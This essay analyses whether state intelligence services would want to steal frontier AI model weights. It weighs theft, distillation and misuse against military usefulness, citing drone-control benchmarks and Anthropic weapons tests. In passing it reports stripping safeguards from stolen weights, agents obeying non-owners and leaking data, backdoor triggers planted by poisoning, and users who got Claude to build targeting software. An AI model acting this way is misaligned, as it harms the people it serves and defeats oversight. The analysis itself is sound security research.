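# Would State Intelligence Services Want to Steal General-Purpose Frontier AI Models?

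## What is the argument, and what would be stolen?

Theft of model weights is a concern in AI security, the protection of AI systems from attackers. Weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They come from a few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which mostly keep the weights secret. Many security plans assume that foreign intelligence services will try to steal them. Sceptics argue that these services have little reason to do so, because the models are generalist chatbots of limited military value and armed forces need specialised systems.

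### Weights and what a thief could do with them

A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. After a vast number of adjustments, the weights encode patterns from the training data, and the developer stores them as files.

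Some developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). By independent measures, Kimi K3 is within one generation of the American frontier. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, so theft is an issue for closed models, which customers can use but not copy.

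In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) noted that a thief who had copied the weights would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are now old, but developing a model still costs far more than running a stolen copy. A thief would avoid nearly all of the development cost, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system built from scratch.

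A thief who runs the model on private machines also escapes the developer's monitoring. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that the thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. But Banerjee thinks a state would struggle to sell public access to the stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The state would also learn little from the weights about how the developer built the model, beyond its architecture.

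### General-purpose models and specialised systems

A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, while a specialised system does one job. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes two military examples of specialised AI, neither of which requires a frontier model. The first is the small models that Ukraine's armed forces deploy at scale. These have millions of parameters (roughly, weights), which makes them about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, the text-based models behind chatbots. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with about one-fourteenth the power of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The second is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

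The line between the two categories is less sharp than these cases suggest. "Chatbot" describes one way of using a general-purpose model, and the same weights can drive an agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Specialised products can also start from general models. Defense One (2026) reports on start-ups that adapt open models for classified settings, with extra training for surveillance or for command and control. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that generality makes civilian models cheaper to convert to military use than narrow ones, since a customer-support model can be adapted for intelligence analysis. How much a state gains from converting a general model, compared with building a small system from the start, depends on the task and can't be judged from the label "general-purpose".

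### Four things a state might take

A state that wants a frontier developer's capabilities can try to obtain the weights, the training methods, the model's outputs, or access to the running model, each of which has different uses.

Stolen weights provide a working model at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that training methods instead give the ability to build models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A spy who had obtained this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but the technique could have improved every language model trained afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.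 A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a poorly equipped state would get more from the weights.

Outputs are the answers a model gives. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. Just Security calls the technique well established and often legitimate. The teacher's weights never leave its owner's computers. All three leading American developers have accused China of training copies on American outputs, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US government commission on relations with China.

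Access means using the model where it already runs, with an ordinary account or a disguised one. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models this way for intrusions against real victims. The user gets the model's abilities without its weights, but the developer can watch the account and cut it off. The user also gets only what the developer offers. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, from general use. Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

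Evidence about one of these things does not always apply to the others. Distillation by Chinese companies shows strong demand for American models' abilities, but it does not show that an intelligence service wants the weights. It might even suggest that easier methods than stealing them are good enough.

### The usual assumption

RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they result from the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. It argued that future models might matter to national security, so companies should prepare for high-priority operations by nation-states, a threat that discussions of commercial security often left out. The highest of its five security levels is therefore meant to protect against the most capable states. This reasoning is about defence, and a company can sensibly prepare for a strong attacker without proof that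 any intelligence service has decided to attack.

Bengio and colleagues likewise treat closed weights as attractive targets for nation-states and others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that adversaries who stole weights could erase years of technological advantage. An online post, *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, predicts that China will steal both models and methods from poorly protected American companies, and that the United States would do the same if Chinese companies were ahead and kept their models closed. The motive in that case is competition in AI itself, so a model could be worth stealing even if it had no military use.

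### The sceptical argument

Set out in steps, the case against the usual assumption looks like this:

1. States steal what serves military or intelligence ends.
2. Generalist chatbots serve these ends poorly.
3. So the weights of such models rank low as targets.
4. So state theft of the weights is unlikely.

No author appears to have made the whole argument in print. Lohn, who comes closest, told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently, but that this is changing and its incentives are now "mixed". Others make only one step of the argument, usually while debating something else, such as whether governments should restrict powerful chips or the publication of model weights.

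**Step 1** has the least support. To support it, a sceptic would need a historical record of intelligence services choosing not to steal valuable civilian technology that had no military or intelligence use. Thefts on behalf of ordinary industry count against this step. Lohn recalls that around the 2015 meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, American observers hoped that China would give up hacking for commercial gain and confine itself to targets that Washington considered legitimate. Lohn hears less of that hope today. It concerned future restraint, and it came after Operation Aurora, the 2009 intrusions that took intellectual property from American technology companies. Lohn thinks that stealing AI would serve China partly by strengthening its own industry and weakening American companies' position in world markets.

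Many more writers support **Step 2**. Gupta and Reddie argue that states can get weapons-relevant abilities from small, task-specific systems without frontier models. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, say that narrowly tailored military models do better at a given task, and that general models have known failures of accuracy. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a long published list of military uses for AI, from missile guidance to logistics, and finds that many are tasks for machine learning in general. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, did a case study of Donovan, a generative AI system for military planning, and found that it lacked computational and geospatial reasoning.

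Some people close to the technology agree in part. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven for analysing drone footage, wrote in February 2026 that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons (WBUR 2026). Both commented during a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei was referring only to the most demanding use, and Shanahan also noted that government offices already used Claude widely, including for classified work.

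Most of these critics have weapons, targeting or battle planning in mind. They say less about intelligence work, for which step 2 also needs to be true. Much of that work consists of reading, translating, writing and breaking into computers. Lohn thinks leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government report on open weights, warned that other countries could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially".

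The best support for step 2 would be direct comparisons in which small systems beat adapted general models on the same military or intelligence task, or cases in which armed forces tried general models and gave them up. Sustained use of general models in operations would undermine it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven software, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in a day. Such use shows that commanders wanted the tool, but not that it worked well. For predicting theft, however, what commanders want may matter more. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises armed forces for fielding undertested AI, including general models, despite known errors, and Khlaaf and colleagues worry about the same models feeding surveillance and targeting. If they are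 right, a model's unreliability is a poor guide to whether a state will try to obtain it.

**Step 3** does not follow from step 2 alone, because a ranking of targets depends on what else a service could steal and how else it could get the same abilities. The weights of an excellent model could still rank low if a free alternative were nearly as good. Banerjee argues that stolen frontier weights add little if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Khlaaf and colleagues call the security case for limiting the release of weights "unsubstantiated", partly because attackers can extract much from a model by querying it. They are writing about publication, but their reasoning also applies to theft. Conversely, a model with no military use could rank high because it would help a country's companies or, as Banerjee says of unreleased models, speed up the thief's own AI research.

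Lohn also argues that China in particular might hold back because it is competing for reach, with cheap models that are good enough for most uses, and cares less than American companies about having the very best. Lohn adds that the Chinese government distrusts foreign technology and knows that a developer can plant hidden triggers in a model with as few as 250 documents. The most direct way to judge step 3 would be to see a service's actual collection priorities. Without those, it would help to know how far closed models outperform open ones on the tasks that matter to a state, and whether spies who got inside an AI company looked for the weights or for something else.

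### Wanting a model and being able to steal it

**Step 4** moves from what states want to what they will do, and nobody cited here draws that conclusion. A service may take a low-priority target because it is easy, or leave a high-priority one alone because it is too well guarded. The expected consequences of discovery also affect the decision. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, since the developers would tighten their security afterwards.

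The evidence on whether states could steal model weights gives the sceptic little support. Lohn describes many American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. They also found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A competent theft might never become public, so these two findings don't show that states could have stolen weights and chose not to.

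A failed attempt to steal a model's weights is therefore better evidence of whether states want them than the absence of a known success, because it would show that a state wanted the weights enough to try. Better security could also make theft rare without making any state want the models less. Step 4 would then be true, but for a reason unrelated to how good chatbots are as military tools.

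## Why might a general-purpose chatbot be a poor military tool?

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is that general-purpose chatbots serve military and intelligence purposes poorly. The Royal Australian Air Force says on a short learning page that general-purpose models "do not meet battlefield requirements". Some of the reasons for this view apply to every large model, some only to the chatbot as its developer sells it, and some mainly to models that are now two or three years old.

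### Response time

A machine that reacts to moving objects has to look, decide and act many times a second. A drone closing on an object at 20 metres a second moves 2 metres between frames if its onboard software processes ten camera frames a second. If it instead sends a picture to a large remote model and waits two seconds for the reply, it moves 40 metres, and by then the picture is out of date.

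Both rates are realistic. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu et al., 2026) describes a vision system that ran at ten frames a second on a 180-gram computer suitable for a drone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) reports a test in which ten models flew drones by choosing one action at a time (move, turn, think or declare arrival). Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model for robots, took two seconds per action, GPT-5 took 1.4, Claude Opus 5 took 2.9 and Gemini 3.7 Flash took 3.5.

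The team had trained a small open model of two billion parameters on drone data. In simulation, the frontier models still did better than it, with Gemini 3.7 Flash completing 64% of its runs. On a real drone, where the video and command links added delay, the small model succeeded in 11 of 20 flights, Gemini in nine and Claude in six. Twenty flights are too few to tell whether the small model or Gemini is better. The gap was wider on moving targets, where the small model reached five of ten, Claude two and Gemini none.

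A poor connection makes the delay much worse. Cai and colleagues calculated that their field radio would need about eight seconds to send a single picture, and a remote model would then take another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds to answer. By contrast, *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a small language-and-vision model that runs on an onboard computer and issues a steering action every 51 milliseconds. The table shows how far the drone in the example would travel in these times.

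| System | Time per decision | Distance at 20 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small onboard model, steering only | 0.05 s | 1 m | *LiteVLA-H* |
| Onboard vision software | 0.1 s | 2 m | Cai and colleagues |
| Two-billion-parameter model on a server chip | 0.6 s | 12 m | Park and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 28 m | Park and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 70 m | Park and colleagues |
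| Remote model over a slow field radio | about 10 s | about 200 m | Cai and colleagues |

The delay therefore comes from a model's size and location, and a small model running close to the camera can be fast. Settings also affect the delay. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), GPT-5 took an average of 25.8 seconds to make a landing decision, many times longer than it took per action in the 2026 test. Large models in 2026 are still too slow to steer a fast drone from moment to moment.

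General-purpose models are much better at decisions that can wait a few seconds. Park and colleagues also had each model command four simulated drones by sending written orders to a separate AI pilot on each one. In the hardest missions, the drones had to find three numbered signs, and the model had to add the numbers and send a drone down the matching corridor. Across 30 missions of varying difficulty, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 93% and Claude Opus 5 in 87%. The small model that had flown well succeeded in 3%, because its extra training covered flying but not commanding. It suits an armed force that wants one quick drone, but a large model is more useful for coordinating several. A large model can also help before take-off, for instance when engineers are writing the drone's software.

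### Power, weight and lost connections

Edge devices, the computers on the drone, vehicle or sensor itself, have little power or memory to spare. The computer that Cai and colleagues chose draws 25 watts and has 16 gigabytes of memory, which the model must share with the vision and navigation software. Even small general models that handle both images and text took 2.8 to 7.6 seconds per answer on it. The team settled on a language model with half a billion parameters and used it only when the camera detected a new kind of object. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) also found that uncompressed vision-language models could not meet the time limits of autonomous edge robots.

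Running a model on a remote server reduces the load on a drone but makes the drone depend on a connection. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026), each answer computed on board used about 26 joules from the drone's battery. Moving half of the work to a remote server cut this to 15 joules, and moving all of it gave the fastest answers. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) that an enemy can destroy or degrade the data centre or the network in wartime, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. They work for EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells language models for offline military use.

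*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, which the Finnish researchers Johansson and Riihonen first presented in May 2025, raised the same problem. It concluded that large language models needed regional cloud services and could not run locally. Useful mid-sized models can now run locally. The 20-billion-parameter model behind EdgeRunner's product produced 95 tokens a second on a high-end laptop, faster than most people read.

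Shrinking a model, however, tends to make it perform worse. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945 and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. Three frontier models scored between 0.67 and 0.95, depending on the type of scenario. Three small models, which ran on a gaming laptop, never scored above 0.41 and took 17 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing them further made them only somewhat faster and much worse. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with the laws of war in 31% of the relevant decisions at full precision and in 7.5% after compression. Two of the frontier models were also on the panel of AI judges, which may have raised their scores, though probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

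The size limit applies to all large models, including those of 2026, but only in some places. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, an official named Anderson said that AI at the strategic level is "almost entirely unconstrained by store and compute", while conditions "down at the foxhole" are very different. An intelligence headquarters is closer to the strategic level. It has mains electricity, its own secure network and room for servers, so a drone's battery limits are no reason for it to ignore a frontier model.

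### Confident errors

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next and adding it. The result can be fluent but wrong, with nothing in the wording to warn the reader. In August 2025 a retired US Army colonel and statistician, who had served as an intelligence officer with special operations units, argued on these grounds that language models are of limited use in counterterrorism and can do harm there. As an example, the colonel cited Google's AI tool, which called "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" a pangram, a sentence containing every letter of the alphabet. The sentence lacks a D and a G. The tool had followed the pattern of the familiar version, which ends in "dog" and is a pangram.

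The colonel added that intelligence officers have to state how certain they are, whereas a language model typically gives an answer without a measure of its uncertainty. The colonel also cited research on users of AI tools. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google search or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the least engagement and the poorest results, and copied and pasted more as the study went on. Becker and colleagues found that AI tools could slow experienced programmers down, and Runco argued that the creativity of generative AI is predictable and not truly inventive. The colonel feared that planners who rely on such tools would lose the understanding gained by making a plan themselves, and recommended training in probability and better data management instead.

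None of these studies tested counterterrorism analysts, and the programming study used tools from early 2025. The critique also describes the failure of a specialised image system with no language model in it. The colonel had helped to build this software, which finds buildings and road junctions in satellite images, and found that a version trained on European data did very badly in North Africa. Narrow systems also fail outside the conditions they were trained on, so a sceptic can't count this kind of failure against general models alone. The colonel did accept some uses for generative AI, such as filling in the routine paragraphs of an operations order and perhaps helping analysts who can already program.

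Johansson and Riihonen reached a more favourable conclusion after seeing many of the same faults. They questioned Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, about military uses of language models. Copilot agreed that almost anything was feasible, cited sources that did not contain the information attributed to them, and failed to correct these citations when challenged. Its answers on surveillance were close to useless. But it summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and condensed thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. The researchers judged that armed forces could adopt many such uses with very little development work. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so Copilot's worst answers are evidence about an old model.

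Newer models make fewer errors of this kind. In early 2026 the US Army War College gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the oral examination its students take at the end of their course, and no examiner failed any of them. But an oral examination tests knowledge and argument, and a model could pass it and still misread a new intelligence report. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best legal record but still broke the laws of war in 8% of the relevant decisions. Its decision score fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, where civilians and protected buildings complicate the choice.

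Language models of every size make confident errors, and the problem is worse in small ones. When Cai and colleagues connected their tiny model to a simulated drone without safeguards, the rate of successful landings among moving people fell from 34% to 6%. It rose to 96% after they let the model look up stored safety information and restricted its answers to a fixed format, so the surrounding software made more difference than the model did.

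### Missing military knowledge

General-purpose models are trained mostly on public text, so their training data does not include a state's classified reports, war plans or internal databases. They can still answer many questions about published doctrine. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin et al., 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or older, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. None of the models had military training, and average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%.

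FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI tried to measure how much such training adds. They further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They then compared the result, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5 on four sets of questions: combat arms such as infantry (180 questions), combat medicine (446), cyber operations (142) and general military knowledge (5,000). Both models answered each set at three levels of reasoning effort, giving twelve comparisons. Another language model marked the answers. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three comparisons and GPT-5 in two. The other seven showed no significant difference.

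There are reasons to be cautious about the "parity" claimed in the paper's title. Everyone who wrote it works for the company that sells the model. They keep the questions secret, although American military staff can ask for an audit, and they report only relative errors, so readers can't tell how many answers either model got right. Because the sets of questions are small, a large difference can also count as a tie. On cyber operations at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the test was too small to rule out chance. An expert wrote that set without AI help. For the other three, the company adapted the automated process that had produced its training records, and officers then checked the questions. The company removed near-duplicates, but the remaining questions may still have suited its own model.

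Researchers at Korea University did similar work outside the defence industry. In *SALUTE* (2026), they trained a model on public American military doctrine, government documents and a decade of defence news. They found that it performed strongly on defence questions and had competitive general abilities.

If EdgeRunner's result holds up, it supports the sceptic's case. A state that wants soldiers to be able to look up doctrine or first aid can train a free model and put it on a laptop without stealing anything. The comparison is weaker evidence about harder work, such as planning or analysis, and GPT-5 is well behind the frontier of late 2026. EdgeRunner 20B is also a general-purpose model with extra training, so its success is little evidence in favour of systems built from scratch for one job.

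Chatbots lack access to secret data more than they lack the ability to use it. Software can find the relevant passage in a document and add it to the user's question, so the model does not need to have learned the document in training. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is often cheaper than retraining, according to Johansson and Riihonen. Armed forces can also train a model on their own files. In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the US Army's AI centre announced a model that was trained on Army data and runs without a network, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. Both methods require the owner of the secrets to trust the computer that runs the model. A foreign service could hardly send its secrets to an American company's servers, but it could use them with a model whose weights were on its own machines. The objection is therefore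 a good reason to avoid a rented chatbot, but it may also be a reason to want the weights.

### Refusals

Developers train chatbots to decline many requests about violence and weapons, which armed forces deal with every day. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. GPT 5.2 answered 4% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 39% and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 67%. This is another EdgeRunner paper, and the company has an interest in showing that ordinary models serve soldiers badly. The veterans also chose questions that they expected models to refuse, so the figures don't show how often models would refuse in routine military work.

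Other tests found far fewer refusals. The three frontier models in *WARBENCH* refused between 8% and 18% of the scenarios. Johns and colleagues found that refusals were rare, but they had removed violent wording from their questions. Refusals can also look arbitrary. Li and colleagues report that the frontier models all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable.

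Training a model for military use does not necessarily stop it from refusing. EdgeRunner 20B answered only 3% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the OpenAI model it was based on. Refusals are still common in 2026, but they result from developers' choices, not from a limit on what large models can do. They would hinder a thief much less than a customer, because a thief could retrain the model.

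### Behaviour that varies

Engineers who certify a control system want to know that it will respond to the same situation in the same safe way every time. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and a slight change in the question can change the answer. Johansson and Riihonen got different suggestions from Copilot when they repeated a conversation on another day. Within a single conversation, Copilot produced a recommendation to use language models for wargames and then a statement that they were unsuitable. The researchers called this unpredictability a significant obstacle to military adoption and thought any final product would need very extensive testing.

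Agents increase the risk because they take actions as well as answer questions. Defense One (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which scientists from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere tested agents that ran on Claude or the Chinese model Kimi. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. The two models come from developers in different countries, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to one company's product. EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Saltsman, told Defense One that agents from the large AI companies pose a particular risk to the military, though he sells a competing agent called WarClaw.

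This problem remains in 2026, and it affects small language models as well as large ones. Engineers can contain it by giving the model less to decide. In the drone system of Cai and colleagues, the language model can output only whether an object moves and how much room to leave around it, and conventional software flies the drone. Armed forces can also keep a person in charge. US Cyber Command tests whether a model does what its operators intend and has ruled out fully autonomous use, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Precautions like these may keep general-purpose models out of missiles for a long time. They hinder translating intercepted messages or drafting reports much less, since an analyst can check the output before anyone acts on it.

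## Can a general-purpose model build specialised weapons software?

A large model is too slow to steer a fast drone and too big to run on one, but neither limit matters if the model writes the drone's software weeks before the flight. The program is small, runs on the drone's computer and needs no connection to the model. This is the main reply to step 2 of the sceptical argument. Armed forces may well need specialised systems, as the sceptic says, and still want general-purpose models that their engineers can use to build them.

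The evidence comes from tests of how well models program robots and drones, and from accounts of people who used a model for weapons work. Anthropic, which sells the models and campaigns for particular AI policies, published much of it.

### Programming a machine and steering it

A model can be bad at controlling a machine but good at programming one. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) put five recent Claude models in direct control of a simulated robot and found that they often misread their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, though this rate is not typical because the researchers chose scenes that would bring out failures.

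Models have done better when they write code for a robot. In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of its employees to program a robot dog, one with Claude's help and the other with only the internet. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without human help, and it was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time of the first experiment, had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. None of the employees were robotics experts, so the result does not show that Opus 4.7 is faster than experts. Ilie and colleagues also say that language models are far from solving robotics.

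Similar evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) gave a model some instructions and had it write all the code for a drone's command and control system, including mapping, mission planning and safety procedures. Burke then used the system on a real drone in flight.

*DroneBench*, by the aerospace engineer Holder, tested models on four drone-control problems, most of which had taken Holder an hour or two to solve. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 60% of the time, up from 20% for Claude three months earlier. One problem required the model to retrain a general image-and-text model to look at a picture and choose a direction to move. Opus 4.6 produced a flawless result. This was an easy version of the problem, with clear arrows in the pictures, and Holder ran it only once for each model, but a general-purpose model had still made a specialised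 one without help. Holder also found the models weaker at drone control than at ordinary programming, and suspects this is because most drone-control code is in defence contractors' private files, where models cannot learn from it.

The most demanding test on a real drone comes from Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a collaboration with the AI testing company Andon Labs. The task was to write software that lets a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon split the task into five parts and wrote its own solution to each with the help of coding agents. It then tested whether 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could match these solutions. Andon ran the tests itself, and Anthropic had no access to them. Andon describes the benchmark as independent, though based on the joint project, in its post *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*.

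Claude Fable 5 did best. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos but has strong safeguards against misuse. In its best runs, Fable 5 matched or beat Andon's solutions on four of the five parts, and on average it did so on three. It failed to turn video of the office into an accurate map. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than Andon's did, but it could not get from room to room and flew the drone into a wall it had classified as a doorway. OODA Loop's brief *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, which seems to be about the same test, describes a drone "gliding through doorways" after its target. According to Anthropic, people working with AI produced the software that completed the whole task, and no model had yet done it alone.

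### Anthropic's weapons tests

Unlike these tests, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) involves a weapon, though only in simulation. It measures how well models write software for a small armed drone, as well as how well they find people from their photographs and posts. It compares four Anthropic models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5) with the open-weight Kimi K3.

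Each model received a written brief, a place to write and run code, and a simulated drone with a camera. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote the flight software, launched the drone and got back the kind of data an engineer would have after a test flight. It could then revise the code and launch again until it had used up its launches. It had no internet access or human help. Conditions changed slightly at every launch so that a model could not succeed by memorising one scene, but all the models faced the same set of scenes.

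In the guidance test, the drone had to fly into a vehicle a few hundred metres away. Anthropic used nine settings, which differed in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. Each model had five trials per setting and 12 launches per trial, for a total of 540 launches per model. The table shows how many hit the vehicle.

| Model | Parked, conspicuous car | Same car at road speed | All nine settings |
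|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The easiest setting accounts for almost half of Opus 5's hits and nearly all of Kimi K3's. Roadside clutter and changes of speed cut Opus 5's hit rate on the moving car from 47% to 30%. When the car was a dull colour, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches and the other models never did. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. An enemy in wartime would do all of these things, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how the software would perform in battle.

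The figures count every launch, including the first attempts with untested code, but an armed force would use only the final version. That version may have hit more often than the average, at least in the settings where a model had some success. Each cell in the first two columns of the table represents only 60 launches from five trials, so the difference between the two Mythos models could be due to chance, but the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large for that.

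Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lead partly to how it worked. It changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview, and it tried its code in its own simple simulation before using up a launch. Careful programmers in any field work this way. If these habits explain much of the lead, training a model to write better commercial software could also make it better at weapons software, even if its developer doesn't intend that.

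In another test the drone had to drop a weight near a target, and each model had 15 launches per trial. Anthropic counted a flight as successful if its median miss was under five metres. Every model did well with a stationary, marked target. Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded on nearly all of them. When the target moved at about three metres a second, a jogging pace, Mythos Preview succeeded on 77% of flights, Opus 5 on 76% and Kimi K3 on 53%. In the hardest setting, with a weaving target and gusts of wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and no other model succeeded on more than 7%.

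In the last navigation test, the drone had to fly a route while its GPS signal failed or gave false positions, as often happens in the war in Ukraine. Each model had 12 practice flights, then five scored ones. With a good signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5's drone finished within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3's typically ended up more than 100 metres away. Every model had trouble with a false signal that drifted slowly, and none could cope with the hardest setting.

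Anthropic calls these results "a floor rather than a ceiling", because real engineers would also have the internet, existing code and people to spot mistakes. This is a fair description of what a team could write with a model's help, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what would work in the field, because code that succeeds in a simulator can fail on a real aircraft. The simulated scenes were much simpler than real ones, but some real drones have better cameras than the simulated one, or a separate device for tracking the target, which would have helped with the most common failures in the harder settings. Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace hardware tests for software that has to work in battle.

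The scores may already be out of date. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations".

### People who used Claude for weapons work

On the same day as the test results, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on customers it had banned. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes six cases related to conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None of these users had access to Fable or Mythos.

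A researcher in China used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences and for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts and ranked them as targets. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic used account data and content flagged by its safeguards to link the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

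This case is hard to reconcile with step 2. The user apparently did military research, and the product was a specialised military system. It was a desk-based planning tool, so the response times and battery limits of drones did not matter. But Anthropic does not report that the PLA adopted the software or that its calculations were correct.

Another user in China worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes, apparently hoping to sell it to the Chinese navy. Claude wrote parts of the control software, but much of the work was paperwork. It drafted a specification for the system that would aim and time the weapon, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a briefing for executives. It also used public information to compare the design with American systems. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to act as a hostile reviewer and then revised the text in response. Anthropic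 believes that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not identify which one.

Accounts of military AI tend to leave out the specifications, test plans and certification documents that somebody has to write before a navy buys a weapon. A general-purpose model is well suited to writing these, whereas a model that recognises ships in photographs is no help. It may save a manufacturer months of drafting, though that would not necessarily make the weapon better.

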